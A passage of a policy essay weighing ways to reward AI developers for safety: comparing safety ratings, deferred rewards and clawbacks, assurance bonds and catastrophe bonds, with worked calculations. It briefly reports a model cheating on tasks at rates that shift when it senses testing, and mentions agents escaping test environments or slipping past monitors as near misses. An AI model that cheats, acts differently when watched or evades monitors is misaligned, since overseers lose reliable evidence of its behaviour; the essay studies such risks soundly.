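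The ratings measure different things, so they could disagree even if both were perfectly accurate. IBM disclosed a great deal about how it builds its models, which the Stanford index counts, but had not published the one document that the Seoul promises call for. IBM might reply that its fairly small models pose little risk of catastrophe, but neither rating measures that risk.

Differences in measurement explain a separate conflict, over how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheats. Gray Swan found that it cheated in 4.1% of runs, while peralice's small experiment found 34%. Both tried to measure the same behavior, but in different environments. Awareness of being tested affected the rate in peralice's experiment and may have widened the gap.

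The two new model ratings may also reach different results because they treat downloadable models differently. Artificial Analysis runs these models on its own machines without the separate filters a company might add, but tests closed models through the developer's service. This makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could do, since an attacker who downloads a model need not install a filter. It is less useful for assessing a hospital's use of the same model behind good filters.

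Differences in weight seem to matter less, as they did for ESG ratings. Anthropic's grades match or beat every rival's in all six of the institute's domains, so almost any set of weights would keep it first. Weights matter more in the middle of the ranking. Z.ai does worse than Meta in four domains and both get an F on existential safety, but Z.ai gets a C− for current harms and Meta gets a D−. Taking the letter grades at face value, Z.ai would overtake Meta if current harms counted for more than about 44% of the total, instead of a sixth.

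It is harder to explain why SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind while the institute's experts placed Google DeepMind above Meta. Both ratings used the same indicators, so scope doesn't explain the difference. The experts may have weighted the indicators differently or judged the same text more leniently. Another possible cause is that Google DeepMind expanded its framework between the two ratings to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use. Without the experts' individual grades, nobody outside the institute can tell these explanations apart.

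### How much of a grade a company could earn on paper

A government considering rewarding companies for their grades from the institute would want to know what a company has to do to improve them. The table sorts the 37 indicators, based on the institute's definitions, by whether they mainly concern documents and public statements, practices, or results.

| Domain | Documents and statements | Practices | Results |
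|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 5 |

The five results are four sets of benchmark scores and the company's record of incidents. If the experts weighted the indicators within each domain equally, documents would make up about 45% of the overall grade, practices another 45% and results 9%. Some indicators are hard to classify. Counting published research, a company's legal structure and its reporting of incidents as documents would raise the share for documents to about 55%.

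Under the 45% figure, a company with an A for every document and an F for everything else would score about 1.8 and rank fourth of the nine, ahead of Meta. The experts would probably not allow this, since they marked Meta down in governance because its treatment of critics contradicted a reasonable whistleblowing policy. But they gave four companies without a published framework slightly higher grades just for signing safety commitments, which one expert called "generic and used only as a reference".

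Published documents can be useful. Critics and courts can hold a company to its published framework, and California and New York require large developers to follow theirs. If a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, outsiders can also check those instructions, which they could not otherwise see.

The 45% for practices is less reliable than it looks, because the experts mostly learn about practices from what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. If the eight researchers studying deception did excellent work and their employer published none of it, the experts would see much the same evidence as if the team did not exist.

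The institute concluded in the index that companies' stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The experts found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if dangers came close. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had reported a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and what they did.

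The grades are expert judgements, so they allow only a rough check. Across all nine companies, the rank correlation between grades for safety frameworks and grades for current harms is 0.74. Nearly all of this comes from the three leaders, which do well in both. Among the other six, the correlation is 0.06. Z.ai and Alibaba had published no framework and each received a C− for current harms, while Meta and xAI had each published one and received a D− and an F. Six companies are too few to show that frameworks make no difference, but the grades suggest that, outside the leading group, a government could learn little about a company's harms from the quality of its framework.

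### If a grade carried money or legal protection

Ratings have done some good even without rewards. The institute's experts found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm, and that almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. Companies also disclosed facts in the survey that no law required them to publish. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use.

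The institute can also follow companies over time, because it kept 35 of the 37 indicators from its previous edition. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It is uncertain whether the ratings caused any company to improve, since several expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But the institute didn't need a law to start grading companies, and it can grade Chinese and French companies that an American state could not inspect.

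eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A reward would treat them as if they did.

The index lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its tables but a C+ in its text. A C+ starts at 2.3, and the tables round every score down. The discrepancy is harmless in a report, but if a government paid $20 million for a C+ or better, it would determine whether OpenAI received the money. Rounding to the nearest letter instead would give OpenAI a C+ and raise xAI from an F to a D−.

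The reward would also favour the cheapest improvements. Mistral has no safety framework. If it published one that earned a C+, its overall score could rise from 0.33 to as much as 0.71, just enough for a D−. A consultant could write most of the framework in a few weeks, and the grade would improve whether or not Mistral followed it.

Some indicators would be awkward for a government to reward. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. Another covers whether a company has endorsed a call organised by the institute to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A campaigning nonprofit may reasonably include these, but a state that rewarded the overall grade would be paying companies to sign a political statement. A company that missed the cut-off could also object that one of the seven experts leads a group campaigning for AI regulation, and that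 one indicator grades companies on their attitude to regulation. To defend its decision in court, the government would probably have to disclose the individual grades, which the institute keeps confidential.

Legal protection would be a riskier reward than money. If an overall grade of C or higher protected a company from some lawsuits, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all qualify, though none of them got more than a D+ for existential safety. Good marks for information sharing raised their overall grades, so the protection could cover the harms for which the experts found them least prepared. If the government also required at least a C in each domain, no company would qualify today.

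A better use of the ratings would be to help a government decide which companies to inspect first, such as those that raters disagree about or those that do well on documents and badly on results. The government could also reward individual practices that its own officials can check. Practices that the experts found missing almost everywhere, such as independent review of safety tests, are good candidates because the government would rarely reward companies for work they already do. Rewarding a practice would add less once a law required it, so the government would then have to stop rewarding it.

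## Paying later, when more is known

Test scores, audits and ratings arrive soon after the work, when little is known about whether it did any good. A government can instead withhold the reward until more evidence comes in. Over the years, former employees talk, lawsuits reveal internal emails, and the harm the work was meant to prevent either happens or does not.

The simplest form is a payment after a waiting period, such as ten years without a serious incident. A government can also pay in stages, releasing part of the reward each year. With escrow, it gives the money at the start to a third party, such as a bank, which pays it out if the developer meets the conditions. With a recoverable reward, the developer gets the money at once and must return it if something goes wrong. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) explains two related terms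 from banking. "Malus" cancels a bonus that a bank has promised but not yet paid, and "clawback" reclaims one already paid.

### The price of a clean decade

Suppose care costs a developer $100 million at the outset and lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, the chance of no incident is 90.4% with care and 81.7% without. If the government promises a reward R after ten clean years, care raises the developer's chance of collecting it by 8.73 percentage points. Care is therefore worthwhile to the developer if

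0.0873 × R ≥ $100 million,

so R must be at least $1.15 billion. A careful developer collects 90.4% of the time, which makes the average cost to the government about $1.04 billion.

Only $100 million of that payment covers the cost of care. The other $936 million or so is what the developer could expect to collect without taking any care, since it would still have an 81.7% chance of a clean record. The government has to pay this extra amount because it can withhold a reward but cannot, under this scheme, take anything the developer already owns.

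Inderst and Opp (2019), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out the best timing for such payments. If the agent does not mind risk, the principal should pay only for the record that most strongly suggests effort, which here is an unbroken run of clean years. They measure how informative that record is by

I = 1 − (chance of a clean record without care / chance with care).

After ten years, I is 1 − 0.817/0.904, or 0.0965. Dividing the cost of care by I gives the same average cost of the reward, $1.04 billion.

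A longer record can only add information, so *I* never falls, and a patient developer should wait as long as possible. But a developer that discounts future money at 15% a year values a dollar due in ten years at 25 cents, so the reward has to be about four times as large, or $4.63 billion. The table assumes that the government does not discount and that the effect of care lasts as long as the wait.

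| Clean years required | Reward for a patient developer | Average cost | Reward for a developer that discounts at 15% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $11.5 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 5 | $2.12 billion | $2.02 billion | $4.27 billion | $4.06 billion |
| 7 | $1.56 billion | $1.46 billion | $4.16 billion | $3.88 billion |
| 10 | $1.15 billion | $1.04 billion | $4.63 billion | $4.19 billion |
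| 20 | $0.67 billion | $0.54 billion | $10.9 billion | $8.9 billion |

The principal spends least by waiting seven years to pay the impatient developer. Under Inderst and Opp's rule, the principal should keep waiting only while I grows by a larger percentage than the cost of delay. I grows by 16% from the sixth year to the seventh, which is faster than the cost of delay. From the seventh year to the eighth it grows by less than 14%, which no longer justifies waiting.

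Paying in ten equal yearly instalments that stop at the first incident would cost more, an average of $1.88 billion for the patient developer and $4.64 billion for the impatient one. The early instalments reward a record too short to reveal much about safety effort. Paying in stages can still make sense. Inderst and Opp find that an agent with attractive alternatives may need one early payment to make the contract worth signing and a later one to motivate effort. For an agent that dislikes risk, they recommend spreading payments over many dates and demanding a better record at each one.

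Stages also matter if care is a yearly expense. Suppose care costs $10 million a year and protects only that year. A single payment of $1.19 billion after ten clean years would be enough to motivate care in all ten. But a developer that has an incident in the second year loses the reward, and then has no reason to spend anything on care in the remaining eight years. Paying $1 billion for each clean year, regardless of earlier incidents, would solve this.

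A recoverable reward suits the impatient developer best, because the developer can use the money in the meantime. If it must return everything after an incident, $2.20 billion up front is enough, and the average cost is $1.99 billion, about half the cost of paying after ten years. However, the government would be trying to recover the reward while victims were suing the developer, and limited liability caps how much it could get back. If the developer could return only half the reward, the reward would have to double, and the average cost would rise to $4.20 billion. Holding the reward in escrow would keep the money safe, but the developer would have to wait for it, as with delayed payment.

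### How little a clean record proves

Most of this expense arises because accidents are rare. A developer that takes care is only 1.1 times as likely to go a decade without an accident as one that doesn't. If ten careless developers joined the scheme, about eight would collect the full reward.

If serious incidents were ten times as common, so that care lowered the yearly chance from 20% to 10%, a clean decade would be more than three times as likely with care as without it. The patient developer's reward would then be $414 million, with an average cost of $145 million. If incidents were ten times rarer, with care lowering the yearly chance from 0.2% to 0.1%, the average cost would be about $10 billion. Deferral therefore works worst for the rarest incidents, which include the catastrophes that governments most want to prevent.

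A treasury might still accept the price if an incident would do enough damage. In the original example, care lowers the chance of an incident during the decade by 8.73 percentage points. If the treasury counts the whole $1.04 billion as a cost, it breaks even when an incident would do about $12 billion of damage, twelve times the threshold for a catastrophic incident under California law.

A record can also look clean because nobody connected the harm to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Waiting gives delayed harms time to appear, but it helps much less with harms that nobody can trace.

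### Near misses, early signs and later discoveries

The government could learn faster by counting near misses, such as an agent that escapes a test environment but is caught before it does damage. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, which suggests that such events may be common enough to count. If near misses are ten times as frequent as serious incidents, a reward for avoiding them would cost the $145 million just calculated instead of $1.04 billion.

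But the developer usually sees a near miss first, and reporting one would cost it a $414 million reward. Suppose a careless developer hides half of its near misses and a careful one reports them all. If both then report near misses at the same rate, 10% a year, the reward gives neither a reason to take care. The reward could also discourage testing, as could a duty to report every test finding.

The government could address this by extending Kaplow and Shavell's discount for self-reporting to near misses. It would forgive those that a developer reports and cancel the reward if the developer conceals any. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar "safe harbor" for violations that companies find through systematic audits, disclose promptly and correct, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. The drawback of forgiving reported near misses is that a careless developer would keep its reward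 if it reported everything, so the government would be paying more for honest reporting than for care.

Companies also have a reason to avoid any defined trigger by calling the event something else. American companies can take back executives' pay when they restate their accounts. By 2019 the number of accounting errors that companies corrected through restatements had fallen sharply, and Rachel Thompson asked on Columbia Law School's blog whether companies were concealing serious errors by calling the corrections "revisions". An AI developer could similarly avoid calling an event an "incident".

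Leading indicators are measures that tend to move before harm occurs, such as how often agents get past their monitors or how long known weaknesses stay unfixed. They are available monthly instead of once a decade, but the developer usually produces them. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, shows how easily pay can distort such figures. The researchers had 206 experienced Indian loan officers assess real past loan applications whose outcomes were already known, and randomly varied how they paid the officers. Officers paid for every loan they approved gave applicants better internal risk ratings, by as much as 0.3 standard deviations. The ratings did not affect their pay, and the researchers had told them so. The ratings still predicted default, but a bank that relied on them alone could mistake a worse set of loans for a safer one.

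Concealed facts that come to light later may be the most useful evidence, because they concern what the developer did and can emerge without a catastrophe. Suppose that within ten years a careless developer has a 30% chance of being exposed by a leak or a lawsuit, while a careful one has a 2% chance of losing the reward over a false accusation. A reward that requires both a clean record and no such finding needs to be only $318 million, at an average cost of $282 million. Even a fairly small chance of exposure helps more than waiting another decade.

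The contract would have to define in advance what counts as carelessness. Deleted test results or a false statement to a regulator would be fairly easy to prove. If the team studying deception stopped after the first hundred situations, there might be nothing to discover. A company that expects someone to search its files in 2036 also has a reason to write less down in 2026.

### Bankers' bonuses after 2008

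Banking is the main test of deferred and recoverable pay. After the financial crisis, regulators concluded that bonuses had encouraged bankers to take risks whose costs appeared only later. Britain introduced pay rules in 2010 and made them stricter over time.

The 2010 rules may have made British banks safer. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) compared the banks with other firms before and after the rules. Contributions to systemic risk, the danger that the whole financial system fails, rose in both groups but rose less at the banks. More of the banks' chief executives also left without being forced out. The rules changed several things at once, so the study does not isolate the effect of delaying bonuses.

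Sakalauskaite and Harris come closer to isolating the effect of a longer wait. In 2016 Britain raised the minimum wait for some senior bankers' bonuses from three years to five or seven, and left it unchanged for others. Sakalauskaite and Harris followed 778 bankers at five large banks from 2014 to 2017, of whom 298 faced the longer wait. Between 2015 and 2016, total pay rose by an average of 8.9% for those 298 and 6.8% for the rest, which suggests that banks compensated bankers for waiting longer.

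Banks also cut back on voluntary deferral. The share of bonuses held back beyond the legal minimum fell from 4.7% to 2.2% for the affected bankers and from 4.5% to 3.5% for the others. So part of the longer wait may have replaced deferral that banks already practised. The affected bankers were more senior, and some took on new legal responsibilities in the same year. The researchers tested for these explanations and still found a difference, but could not rule them out.

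*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) explains why forcing banks to defer bonuses can increase risk. If shareholders want their bank to gamble because they expect a government rescue, a rule about when bonuses are due does not change that, and they can respond by adjusting salaries or the size of bonuses. In the model, moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only if the bankers have good outside offers, and very long deferral always backfires. Top AI researchers do have good outside offers, so a moderate delay in their bonuses might help. But a company whose owners want to release models quickly could rearrange pay in the same way. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp would rather make shareholders put more of their own money at risk.

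The study of loan officers in India provides the cleanest evidence on the effect of delay itself. Cole and colleagues paid some officers immediately and others three months later. The researchers already knew how every loan had turned out, so the delay added no information. It reduced the officers' effort in checking applications by 5% to 14%. It also weakened the harmful effect of paying for every approval, so delay seems to weaken good and bad incentives alike. In other sessions, officers received a sum at the start that they could lose through bad decisions. These officers checked more thoroughly and lent more cautiously, though the loans became only moderately more profitable.

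The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) has since cut Britain's minimum wait for the most senior bankers from seven years to four. The regulator's analysis found that 70% of the bad outcomes of recent risk-taking had come to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. These figures can include only outcomes that somebody eventually discovered. AI regulators have no comparable record of how long harms take to appear, so any waiting period they set would be a guess.

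### Ten years in the AI industry

Much more changes in a decade at an AI company than at a bank. OpenAI, for example, disbanded its superintelligence team within a year of announcing it. A manager who delays a release for more testing is worse off now, while a successor may collect the reward. A manager with a 20% chance of leaving each year has an 11% chance of still being there after ten years. A company could promise departing staff a share of any later reward, as banks can with deferred bonuses, but the government would have to check that it did.

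Models change even faster. Testers were trying to break Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and by November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. If the reward covers a single model and the developer withdraws that model after two years, the next eight years without an incident provide no evidence about it, and the reward has to rise from $1.15 billion to about $5.1 billion. If the reward instead covers the whole company, the company can lose what it earned for careful work in 2027 because a different team was careless in 2034.

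Companies also merge and fail. A contract would have to transfer both the reward and the responsibility for incidents to any buyer, or a developer could sell a risky model and keep its record clean. A developer with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 60% chance of surviving ten years, so a reward deferred that long would have to be about two thirds larger to have the same effect as one certain to be paid. If the reward is instead paid early and recoverable, a developer that fails may be unable to repay it. Governments can pursue the managers instead, though the US Congress was still debating this for banks 18 years after the 2008 financial crisis. *Proposed Bills Would Require Clawbacks for Bank Failures* (2026) describes two bills, introduced in March, that would let the agency insuring bank deposits take back some of the pay of executives and directors.

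The developer also has to believe that a future government will pay. If it puts the chance at one half, the reward must double to have the same effect. The British regulators let banks apply the shorter wait to bonuses already awarded but not yet paid out. That suited the bankers, but it shows that the terms of a long deferral can change before it ends. American AI policy has been even less steady. In May 2026 the White House called off the signing of what would have been President Trump's first executive order on AI safety (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*). On 2 June the president signed an order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Escrow protects a developer from such reversals better than a promise does,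 provided that the government cannot choose who decides whether the record is clean.

### Proposals for AI

Few proposals from 2025 and 2026 seem to address deferral or clawback for AI developers. The closest ones concern researchers. OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, suggests paying for safety research afterward, according to how much progress it made. This works best when people know what they want solved but not who will solve it. Evidence about research can also arrive much sooner than evidence about catastrophes, because other researchers find out within a few years whether a method works. The eight people studying deception could win such a prize if they published a method that others found useful, but the prize would not reward their employer for holding back a dangerous model.

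*Retroactive funding for alignment* discusses a more ambitious idea. Funders would pay for past work if humanity had survived another year, or had survived the arrival of AI as capable as people. Funders with different time horizons could form a chain, so that nobody had to wait for the final result. Survival would be even weaker evidence about any one project than a clean decade is about a developer, because it depends on everyone's work and on luck. The organisers of one such scheme spent about two years trying to start it. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors, they could not find anyone willing to promise the money.

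## Bonds that a developer loses if harm occurs

An *assurance bond* lets a government take a developer's money after harm occurs, instead of only withholding a reward. The developer deposits the money in advance, usually with a third party, and gets it back with interest if no defined harm or breach occurs within a set period. Otherwise it loses some or all of the deposit, which can pay for repairs or compensate victims.

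A deposit gives a developer the same reason to take care as a deferred reward of the same size. If harm occurs with probability p and care costs c, a developer with the promise of a reward R expects

(1 − p) × R − c.

A developer that has deposited D expects

−p × D − c, which equals (1 − p) × D − c − D.

When the deposit D equals the reward R, a developer ends up D worse off with the deposit than with the reward whether or not it takes care, so it makes the same choice about care. Motivating $100 million of care, which took a $1.15 billion reward after ten clean years, therefore takes a deposit of the same size. But the public pays no bonus, whereas the reward cost it $1.04 billion on average. It also collects about $110 million on average from a careful developer, because careful developers sometimes have incidents and lose their deposits.

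The developer's main cost comes from tying up capital. Suppose the deposit earns 4% a year and the developer discounts future money at 15%. A dollar deposited today becomes $1.48 in ten years, which is worth 37 cents to the developer now, so the deposit has to be $3.13 billion to have the same effect. Even a developer certain of getting it back would lose about $2 billion in today's money, twenty times the cost of the care. A five-year bond would cost it about $1.4 billion, though the deposit would be slightly larger. Some of this is not a loss to society, since the deposit can finance other investments.

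No developer would post a bond voluntarily without getting something in return. A government would have to require a bond before a model's release, or offer faster approval or protection from some lawsuits to companies that post one.

Bonds are attractive mainly because nobody has to measure safety effort. If the team of eight misses a kind of deception that later causes harm, its employer loses the deposit, however good the team's test scores were. The employer therefore has a reason to want the team to search thoroughly, including for dangers that no test covers.

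### Bottle deposits and empty pockets

The idea comes from environmental economics. In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed that companies pay for the damage they were known to cause and also deposit a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage they might cause. A company would get the deposit back, with part of the interest, only if it could prove that the suspected damage had not happened and would not happen. This moves the burden of proof from the public to the company. It also makes research into the true risks profitable, because a company with good evidence can recover its deposit. Kysar later recommended the same approach for nanotechnology, whose risks and benefits were very uncertain.

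The deposit on a glass bottle is an everyday example of such a bond. Cornwell and Costanza (1994) point out in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* that the deposit may not cover the cost of the worst way to dispose of a bottle, but it is high enough to make returning the bottle worthwhile. Similarly, a $1.15 billion deposit could motivate an AI developer to spend $100 million on safety even if an incident would do $12 billion of damage, but it would leave the victims more than $10 billion short.

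Cornwell and Costanza tested the bond with a computer game in which each player ran a simulated firm for 60 years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, players paid for environmental damage after it occurred, in amounts that depended partly on chance. At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond. Players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond, though the researchers called these results preliminary. The bond always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

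Bonds also address a weakness of ordinary liability, which Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed. A company that owns $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage exactly like one that does $30,000, since it can't pay more than it has. In Shavell's model, a company with assets y that might cause harm L chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × (the smaller of y and L),

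where p(x) is the chance of an accident. If that chance is inversely proportional to x, the best x is proportional to the square root of the amount at stake. A company that owns a quarter of the harm it might cause then spends half as much on care as it should, and has accidents twice as often. Lawfare adds that the race between AI developers makes this worse, because being first to market with a powerful model may be worth so much.

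A bond does not make a company richer, so it cannot solve this problem by itself. But it keeps the money available years later. Without one, a company can spend its assets, pay them out to its owners or move them to another company before anyone sues.

Shavell also found that companies take more care when being careful lets them avoid liability entirely. In the ten-year example, suppose the developer loses its deposit only if an incident occurs and investigators then find that it was careless. If investigators always judge correctly, a careful developer never loses its deposit, and the required deposit falls from $1.15 billion to about $550 million. Investigators still face the problem of observing effort, but only after an incident, when they have a reason to look closely and perhaps the power to seize documents.

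### Unplugged oil wells

Companies that drill for oil and gas on US federal land must post bonds to ensure that they plug their wells and restore the land. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the average bond was worth $2,207 per well in 2008 and $2,122 in 2018. Cleaning up a well cost about $71,000 on average, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a group that monitors government spending. The average bond therefore covered about 3% of the cost, and an operator could save about $69,000 by abandoning an average well and forfeiting the bond.

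Most individual bonds were too small to cover cleanup. GAO put the cost of cleaning up a well at $20,000 in low-cost cases and $145,000 in high-cost ones. *Oil and Gas Bonding Fact Sheet* (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2021) reports that 84% of the bonds, covering 99.5% of the wells, fell short of even the lower figure. Petroleum News reported that fewer than 1% would have covered the higher one.

Old minimum bond amounts explain much of the shortfall. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025) lists a minimum of $10,000 for a single lease, set in 1960. An operator could instead cover all of its leases in a state for $25,000, or all of them nationwide for $150,000, under minimums set in 1951. An operator with 1,000 wells across the country could therefore deposit as little as $150 per well. Between July 2017 and April 2019, the government identified 89 more wells that it would have to clean up because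 the bonds were too small. It has since raised the minimums.

An owner with little money and a small deposit can go bankrupt and leave its wells behind. Remnant, for example, took over ageing oil fields in New Mexico in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy protection within four years, while its leaders moved assets and debts between companies they ran. It left 401 wells, many of them idle, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*.

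Oil wells should be an easy case for bonds, because every well eventually needs plugging, contractors can quote a price, and an inspector can see whether the work is done. Yet for decades the government let bonds fall far below the cost of plugging. AI is a harder case, because nobody can quote a price for the worst harm and developers would have a strong incentive to argue for a low estimate.

Better-designed requirements have worked. A 2001 Texas law made oil and gas companies buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers based each premium on the company's ability to pay and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms produced less and that their environmental records improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with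 better records. Texas required insurance, not a deposit, but the law shows that companies behave differently when bankruptcy no longer shields them. Boyd reviewed American rules that make companies prove they can pay for future damage, and likewise concluded that the rules significantly improve deterrence and recover more of the costs, despite their flaws.

### AI risk bonds

If tying up capital is too expensive for a developer, investors can provide the money. In finance, a bond usually means a loan that investors make in return for interest. Insurers have used a special kind, called a *catastrophe bond*, since the 1990s to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into escrow for a few years and earn a high rate of interest for taking the risk. If a defined disaster occurs in that time, the money pays for the losses; otherwise, the investors get it back.

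*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, *Data & Policy*, 2026) adapts this to the unpredictable behaviour of present-day AI systems, such as confident falsehoods or exploiting loopholes in instructions. Each developer would define in advance the event that triggers payment to victims, because Papyshev and colleagues think any official list would soon be out of date. Independent auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would demand a higher return from developers that looked riskier.

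Their model gives the return that investors require. Let r be the return on a safe investment, so that 1.04 means 4% interest, and let R be what the risk bond must pay if nothing triggers it. Investors believe that the AI system's impact will be μ on average, with s measuring how uncertain they are. They lose everything if the impact is as bad as τ, a negative number, or worse. Then

R = r − (1/a) × ln(1 − (e^(ar) − 1) × e^(−(μ − τ)/s)),

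where a is how much investors dislike risk. The formula comes from setting the satisfaction that investors expect from the risk bond equal to what they get from the safe investment.

With r = 1.04, a = 1, μ = 0, s = 1 and τ = −3.89, investors see a 2% chance of losing their money and require a return of 7.8%. If the chance falls to about 1%, they require 5.9%, which saves the developer about $19 million a year on a $1 billion bond. The developer can get this saving in several ways:

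| Change | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| Improve the system's average impact, μ, from 0 to 0.69 | The system is safer, if investors are right about it |
| Reduce investors' uncertainty, s, from 1 to 0.85 | Depends on whether the system became more predictable or only looks it |
| Move the trigger, τ, from −3.89 to −4.58 | None, and victims of smaller disasters get nothing |

Papyshev and colleagues emphasise that disclosure lowers the developer's costs by reducing uncertainty. But the formula depends only on what investors believe, so a developer that persuades them its system is predictable pays less even if the system has not changed. This makes safety-washing profitable unless the auditors catch it.

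The freedom to choose the trigger is a bigger problem. According to the paper, investors would demand a higher return if a trigger were too narrow or too vague. They probably would do so for a vague trigger, since they could not tell when they might lose their money. But a narrow trigger protects investors, so by the paper's own formula they should accept a lower return. Auditors could give narrow triggers a poor rating, as the paper suggests, but investors who understood the contract would have no reason to care. A government that wanted victims to be covered would have to set a minimum trigger itself.

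### AI catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an AI Frontiers essay by Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, proposes catastrophe bonds for much larger harms, such as an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages the power grid. Governments could require developers to sponsor such a bond as a condition of their licence. According to AI Frontiers' author page, Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he might profit from this market.

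Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year. To attract investors to a new and poorly understood risk, developers would have to add four to six times that amount:

yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money in escrow.

Reti and Weil think a leading developer could afford about $10 million a year. Five developers would then pay a combined $50 million a year, enough to support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. They expect the market to reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if governments require cover and investors gain confidence. But the initial cover, shared by all five companies, is at most half of the $1 billion in damage at which an incident counts as catastrophic under California law.

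If harm occurs, a developer with an assurance bond loses its own money, whereas with a catastrophe bond, investors lose the money held in escrow. The catastrophe bond can therefore encourage safety only through its price. For this reason, Reti and Weil add a surcharge based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of each developer's safety practices.

The table compares what $100 million of each would cost a developer on average, using a multiple of five. In this example, care cuts the yearly chance of harm from 2% to 1%, and any harm uses up the whole sum.

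| Arrangement | Yearly cost without care | Yearly cost with care | Gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance bond | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophe bond, price reflects all of the improvement | $12 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Catastrophe bond, price reflects a tenth of it | $12 million | $11.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Catastrophe bond, price reflects none of it | $12 million | $12 million | 0 |

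The figures for the assurance bond leave out the cost of tying up $100 million, which would be about $11 million a year at the rates used earlier. With that cost included, the two arrangements cost a developer roughly the same.

A perfectly priced catastrophe bond gives six times as much incentive as an assurance bond of the same size, because investors charge six times the expected loss. It therefore matches the assurance bond if its price reflects only a sixth of the real improvement. An index could fail to capture even that much for the sort of work the deception team does, which leaves few public traces. It could also reward companies for paperwork, as current safety ratings partly do.

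The US government charged nuclear plants a fee for covering very large accidents, equal to each plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed rate. Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), observes that this gave operators no reason to reduce risk, except perhaps by building a smaller plant.

An assurance bond motivates a developer only as far as the developer believes it might lose the money. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that the developers that get ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. If a developer thinks care would prevent only a tenth as many incidents as it really would, the deposit has to be ten times as large to persuade the developer to take that care. A price set by outsiders, such as an insurance premium or a payment to investors, has the advantage of being due every year, whatever the developer believes.

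### Whether investors can find the right price

Reti and Weil argue that a market in catastrophe bonds would produce information about risk. To attract investors, developers would have to publish measures of risk and let outsiders audit them. Investors could then assess the risk themselves and compare the returns on different companies' bonds. If a bond failed to sell at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

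*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that catastrophe bonds cannot replace standards, audits and underwriting, which means judging each company's risk before covering it. Developers know far more about their models than investors do, so someone has to carry out a costly assessment before investors can price a bond. The bonds are also expensive because investors must put the full amount in escrow, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to cover many unrelated risks. They make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. Weil is one of the report's many listed authors, but listed authors did not have to agree with all of it. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk and would benefit if the report's recommendations were followed.

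The objection is right about the order of events, because Reti and Weil's scheme needs an index and audits before the first large bond. The market would therefore refine an existing measure of safety rather than create one. Its prices could still be useful, since an investor who stands to lose $50 million has a stronger reason to question an audit than a reader of a safety report does. But a bond might fail to sell for reasons that have little to do with safety. Investors may not understand it, or they may notice that an AI catastrophe would probably lower AI companies' share prices at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that investors protect themselves by betting against technology shares, which would add to the cost.

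### Deciding whether the harm occurred

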